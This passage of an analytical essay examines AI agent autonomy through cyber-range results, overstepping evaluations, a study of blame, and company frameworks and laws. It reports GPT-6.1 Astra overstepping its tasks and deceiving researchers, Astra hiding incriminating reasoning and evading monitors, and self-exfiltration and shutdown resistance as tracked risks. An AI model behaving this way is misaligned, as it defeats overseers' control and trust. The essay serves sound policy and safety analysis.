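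According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before.

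The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. No person guided any of the three models, so the difference between Sol and the two Astra models comes from capability rather than autonomy.

Autonomy's contribution is harder to determine, because the institute didn't also run the Astra models with a person approving each command. The attack would probably have been possible without autonomy, since a patient person could have done the scaffold's job by hand. With autonomy, nobody had to sit there for 15 hours or understand what the commands did.

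The test conditions made the attack easier. The institute used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and switched off both models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to block such requests in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company's network.

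The models attacked the network because the institute had asked them to, so the attack isn't an example of loss of control either. They showed the intelligence and the ability to work alone that loss of control would require, but the test could not show whether they would act against instructions.

### Going beyond the request

Researchers can test separately whether an agent oversteps its instructions. They give it a job with a clear boundary, make it possible to cross the boundary, and count how often the agent does so. In a security exercise, for example, the agent may have permission to attack one machine while others are within reach.

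When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was also significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data or getting around controls. Zero Energy later showed that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so in this case the more capable model followed its instructions more closely.

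An agent that oversteps in none of 100 cases on a test of this kind could still have a true rate of overstepping as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 3,000 cases without any overstepping to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is an improvement, but by the earlier arithmetic, if users respond with runs that are ten times as long, they will see more incidents per run than before.

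Monitors also flag only the behaviour they detect. The same safety overview reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still concludes from its alignment tests as a whole that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often. That is plausible, but any fall in flags could be partly due to behaviour becoming harder to detect.

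In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance. In internal tests, however, the model acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

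GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Sol and overstepped less. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but it overstepped more. Two comparisons from one company are limited evidence, and OpenAI's public account of GPT-6.1 includes few numbers. Still, they are enough to show that nobody can predict from a higher capability score whether a model will overstep more or less.

The tendency to overstep matters more as autonomy increases. If an agent must ask before acting, an attempt to overstep appears as a request that someone can refuse. If it needs no approval, its owner may learn of the attempt only from the agent's own report. Ash's owner, for example, had a report saying that the secret was gone. The second evaluation is therefore as important as the first.

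### Whom people hold responsible

More autonomy may also change whom people blame when an agent does harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read short stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the main comparison, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

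| What the AI does in the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the accounts on the user's orders | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Chooses hacking after the user asks it to make money | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI chose the method, participants saw it as the main cause and blamed it more than the user. Letting it choose the goal as well gave it generative autonomy, which philosophers treat as the more important kind, but made no significant difference to how participants rated it as a cause. They seem to have cared whether the AI decided to hack, but not whether it was pursuing its own project.

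The first and second versions differ in more than the AI's autonomy, though. The user orders a crime in the first but makes an innocent request in the second, and participants would presumably blame the user less for that reason alone. Comparing the second and third versions isolates the effect of autonomy better, because the user doesn't ask for a crime in either, and the ratings hardly changed between those two.

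Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. Participants rated the person as the greater cause in both cases. They may think an AI that follows orders has little choice, while a person can always refuse.

When another version of the story added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants considered the developer an important cause and rated the user lower than before, but rated the AI about the same. In another experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, the tool scored 78 as a cause and the model 69. The user's score fell to 25, half its level when the story described the AI as one system.

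These are opinions about invented stories, and a jury or an angry customer might see things differently. But if people react similarly to real cases, an owner who gives an agent more freedom will tend to get less of the blame for what it does. That would weaken one of the owner's reasons for supervising the agent when supervision matters most.

### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as people give AI systems more control. They accept that agents with some autonomy can be worth the risk, but they oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because such systems could override human control.

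One example is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then checked the alarm against other warning systems and found it was an error. A fully automatic response would have left no time for that check.

One reply, suggested by Anthropic's reasons for making auto mode the default, is that people who have to approve every step get tired and stop reading. In the 200-step example, a reviewer who catches 5% of harmful steps leaves a 17% chance of harm, while one that catches 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment with paid testers, leaves about 2%. In this case, having software do the checking gives the model more autonomy and also makes harm much less likely.

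The reply is a strong argument against asking for approval at every step, but a weaker one against keeping people involved at all. The officers in 1980 could check the alarm against other systems, while a tired programmer clicking "yes" often sees only the command and the agent's explanation of it. People are likely to be more useful when they are asked a few important questions and can check the answers. An agent that takes 200 steps may need to ask about only five of them, such as deleting a database or paying a supplier, if it can easily undo the rest.

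A classifier is also a language model, so it may share the agent's blind spots. If the same file misleads both, the 89% figure no longer applies. The classifier also reviews actions one at a time, whereas a person looking at the whole job may notice that the job itself was a bad idea.

Taken literally, the first half of Mitchell and colleagues' definition would cover every coding agent, since they all write and run code, so the qualifier "beyond limits set in advance" is important. Many such limits, including sealed containers, budgets and expiry dates, work without anyone's constant attention. An expiry date would have ended the nine-day conversation on the first evening. These limits don't depend on the agent's good judgement, but they work only if the agent can't remove them, for example by rewriting its own permissions.

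The owner also needs to be able to stop the agent and be willing to do so on incomplete evidence. Before the nine-day conversation, the owner of two of the OpenClaw agents thought they were replying to each other endlessly, panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The owner had overreacted, but the mistake did very little harm.

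## How safety frameworks and laws treat autonomy and capability

An owner can change an agent's autonomy with a single setting, but many AI rules apply earlier, when a company trains a model or decides whether to release it. Nobody knows then how much freedom customers will give the model, so companies and lawmakers have had to decide what "autonomy" means for a model that is not yet in use.

### OpenAI's "model autonomy"

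The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks from its models, tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and "model autonomy". OpenAI included the last because autonomy is "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition". Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of the company's computers.

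| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when explicitly told to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small code base |
| High | Do open-ended machine-learning work on a real code base that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit, or exfiltrate itself, or do AI research fully autonomously |

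OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

Despite its name, this category measured agentic skill, so a model at the critical level would keep that rating even if every customer required it to get permission before each step. The category also combined very different skills. A model that excelled at research but couldn't earn money would get the same rating as one that could pay for its own servers but had no knowledge of AI.

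The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the category into three. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category", with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions sufficient to cause severe harm "without being directed by a human". Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". This wording is meant to cover both a model following instructions and one that chose the goal itself.

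OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that self-improvement qualified because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to keep track of and could have severe consequences. It thought its account of how the other two could cause severe harm wasn't mature enough yet. It also uses different tests for self-improvement than for those two.

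Automated research deserves separate treatment because it can be dangerous with little operational autonomy. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The researchers could approve everything this assistant did and still make much faster progress. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it sustains, for several months, a pace at which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

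The second version of OpenAI's framework separates ability from permission most clearly in its list of safeguards. OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm because it isn't capable of working autonomously, though this may stop being true when the model improves. It can also argue that the system's design and restricted permissions leave the model no way to do the harm, but this may stop being true when somebody changes a setting. OpenAI partly allows for these changes by testing models with the best scaffolds available and reassessing existing models when their deployment changes significantly.

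The cybersecurity thresholds separate autonomy from capability less carefully. One way for a model to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. The threshold combines knowing how to attack a system with being able to do it alone, so a model that needed an occasional hint from an expert might not meet it.

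### Rules that depend on tools

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the breach and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a version that better reflects future models and "the environments in which they operate".

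OpenAI's new monitoring rules depend on both the model and the setting it runs in. For any model at least as capable as Sol, the company monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Software examines the model's internal activity at each token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

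OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses the same tracked categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High" for self-improvement, but Sol didn't. A customer could still give Sol more autonomy than Astra by letting Sol run all night and making Astra ask before every edit.

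### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has also stopped treating autonomy as a separate risk. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) listed autonomy as a domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model met the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind (2025) reorganised the thresholds around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model works against human control while appearing to cooperate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had three sets of thresholds, for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

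*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, notes that the update merges the last two of these domains. The framework's current text lists agency and tool use among the "cross-cutting capabilities" that assessors consider for every type of risk. This makes sense because agency contributes much more to some harms than to others.

Anthropic made a similar change in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. The October 2024 version replaced it with a checkpoint that required further tests for any model able to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. It also set thresholds for AI research, the first of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

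Version 3, from February 2026, keeps automated research as a concern and adds sabotage. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Reliance and access depend on the model's users, while the capacity to act and deceive depends mostly on the model itself. A company can therefore make a model meet this threshold by giving it more access, without further training.

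### What the narrower thresholds miss

Testing for automated research is more precise than testing for autonomy in general, but it is still difficult. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the "Critical" threshold comes too late. OpenAI would only know that a fivefold acceleration had lasted for "several months" after seven months, by which time nearly three years of progress at the normal pace would have occurred. The essay also argues that OpenAI never defines a generation of progress precisely, and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is lower, at double the normal pace.

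The essay proposes that companies halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This threshold has the advantage of being a single number, but METR said in May that its values above 16 hours were unreliable. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times that limit.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises a different problem with tests of what an agent can do alone. If one agent earns money without help and another fails only because it has to wait for a user's approval, a pass-or-fail test would rate the first as more dangerous, even though a single click would let the second do the same. Feng and colleagues want assessors to examine how much help an agent needs. Companies can partly avoid this problem by removing approval requests during tests, as METR does, but then the result describes the agent's skill and not how people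 will use it.

The thresholds also leave out most ordinary accidents. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Knight Capital's $460 million loss is less than half a percent of $100 billion, and an agent that wipes its owner's email does far less damage than that. OpenAI reasonably handles smaller harms through its other safety work, but this means a model can stay below every threshold and still be a bad choice to manage a company's accounts unsupervised.

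### "Level of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the Act's preamble explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A chatbot easily meets this requirement. The definition separates AI from software that people operate entirely by hand, but it doesn't separate agents from systems that only respond.

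Autonomy appears again in the rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in an annex that include the model's number of users, its size, and "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".

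A model's level of autonomy is hard to specify because it depends on how the model is deployed. Suppose two companies use the same model. A florist has it suggest subject lines for emails and reads every suggestion. A trading firm puts it in a loop, connects it to a brokerage account and leaves it running unattended overnight. The model has no tools until a company connects them, and its operational autonomy is low at the florist's and high at the trading firm.

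The Commission could judge a model's "level of autonomy" by how customers typically use it. But that level would change whenever customers used the model differently, and the developer might not know how they use it, especially if anyone can download the weights. The Commission could instead judge how well the model works alone with the best scaffold available. That can be tested before release and is probably the more useful reading, but it makes "level of autonomy" a measure of agentic skill. The assessment would also need updating, since the same model may perform better with next year's scaffolds.

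The Act avoids this difficulty where it regulates whole systems. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, it requires human oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A recruitment system has particular tools, settings and staff, so an inspector can find out how much it does without human involvement.

In practice, computation thresholds have been easier to apply than any of these terms. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties, partly because its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal computation thresholds. But a computation threshold doesn't directly measure capability or autonomy, and it can't distinguish the florist's use from the trading firm's.

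### Singapore and California

Singapore released guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, at Davos in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) calls it the only formal framework devoted to the subject at the time. As quoted there, the framework defines agentic AI as systems that use agents to "plan across multiple steps" towards a set objective. It acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" in pursuit of a goal that the user defines, so an agent doesn't need goals of its own to qualify.

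This definition includes some independence, but the advice treats the amount as adjustable. Under the guidance, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and choose when a person must approve its actions. Feng and colleagues make much the same separation. The main weakness is that the guidance is voluntary, so the framework itself sets no penalty for ignoring it.

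California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a binding law for companies that develop the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of AI borrows the European idea that systems vary in their autonomy. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

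The incident must involve the model doing one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. It could act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

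Only the second of these depends on operational autonomy. This is sensible, because an AI needs very little autonomy to give dangerous advice. The word "meaningful" is also well chosen, because Anthropic's paid testers approved many dangerous commands, but a court would have to decide how carefully someone must look for it to count as meaningful.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Singapore's framework | California's SB 53 |
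|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Developers of general-purpose models | Organisations that deploy agents | Developers of the largest models |
| Role of autonomy | One criterion for designating a model | A setting to limit before deployment | Part of the definition of some harms |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to consider what its model might do unsupervised, but the developer's customers decide how much supervision the model gets. Singapore's framework addresses those customers, but it isn't binding.

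### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for individual agents. A certificate would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent never exceeds that level. An outside body, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, would test the agent privately and issue or refuse the certificate.

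Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent, which could help someone combining several agents into a team. Agents that are all at the lowest level will each wait for instructions, while those all at the highest may hardly communicate. Assessors could also focus on what matters at each level, such as how well an agent that works alone plans, or whether one that consults its user asks at the right times.

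The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool, or even after moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Minor changes could get a quicker review. This is the right rule, but it would be hard to keep up with, because coding agents get new models every few months and users add tools in minutes. Either the outside body would have to approve an enormous number of small changes, or many certificates would be out of date.

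A certificate for a low autonomy level could also give false comfort. An agent that asks for approval at the right moments meets its obligation even if the user approves everything without reading it. Assessors also have to show that the agent never exceeds its level, and a few hundred clean tests aren't enough to rule out rare behaviour.

### Rating capability and permission separately

Zheng and colleagues' two scales, which ExxonMobil developed for its own agents, don't need an outside body. Reviewers first assess what the whole system can do. This matters when several agents work together, because as a group they may be more capable than any one of them. In the company's system for repairing drilling data, each component can handle only its own tasks, but together they can find a gap, work out its cause and start a repair.

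The capability rating sets the highest permission level the reviewers can consider. They start at that level and move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company doesn't deploy the system. The reviewers pay particular attention to whether people can undo an action. A coding agent's changes to a stored program are usually easy to reverse, but commands to a chemical plant may not be.

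The company can later raise or lower the permission level without reassessing the system's capability. For example, the data-repair system could go back to only recommending repairs if conditions changed. Zheng and colleagues expect most of the company's agents to stay in the lowest three levels, where people do the work themselves or supervise it.

The main objection is that the company judges its own risks. It has good reason to avoid corrupting its own data, but less reason to worry about harm to outsiders, who have no say in the rating. Zheng and colleagues tell other organisations to use their existing risk assessments, so two companies could give the same agent very different permissions. Zheng and colleagues also haven't yet reported how often different reviewers reach the same rating.

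### Two properties out of three

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes regulating AI by how many of the three a system has. Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans* says that systems combining all three "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". The details of the proposal are in the *Appendixes*.

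| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
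| Over the computation limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The outright ban depends on computation and would last until an international agreement lifted it. The proposed limits are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. The second limit covers connected networks as well as single models, so a company couldn't avoid it by dividing the work among thousands of agents.

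For systems below the limits, Aguirre relies heavily on liability. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes that developers and operators of systems with all three properties pay for any harm, even if nobody was careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or "passive". In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that the permitted systems, including intelligent, general "oracles" that only answer questions, would still be extremely useful.

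Aguirre anticipates that someone could add a scaffold to an oracle after a regulator has approved it. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much oversight, and a passive system must stay passive even after modest modification.

This closes the loophole but may leave very few oracles. The tool loop is short, so almost any model that plans and uses tools well enough can easily be made to act. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, which was fair because AutoGPT worked badly, but the same loop around a 2026 model can work all night. A very capable, general model that answers questions today would probably count as having all three properties, even if no one had connected it to a tool.

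A regulator could instead approve the oracle as a complete service and keep the model's weights secure. But customers could copy its answers into their own scaffold, by hand or with a program, and send back the results as new questions. To keep the oracle passive, the provider would have to detect and block this, which would require monitoring what customers do with the answers as well as what the model can do.
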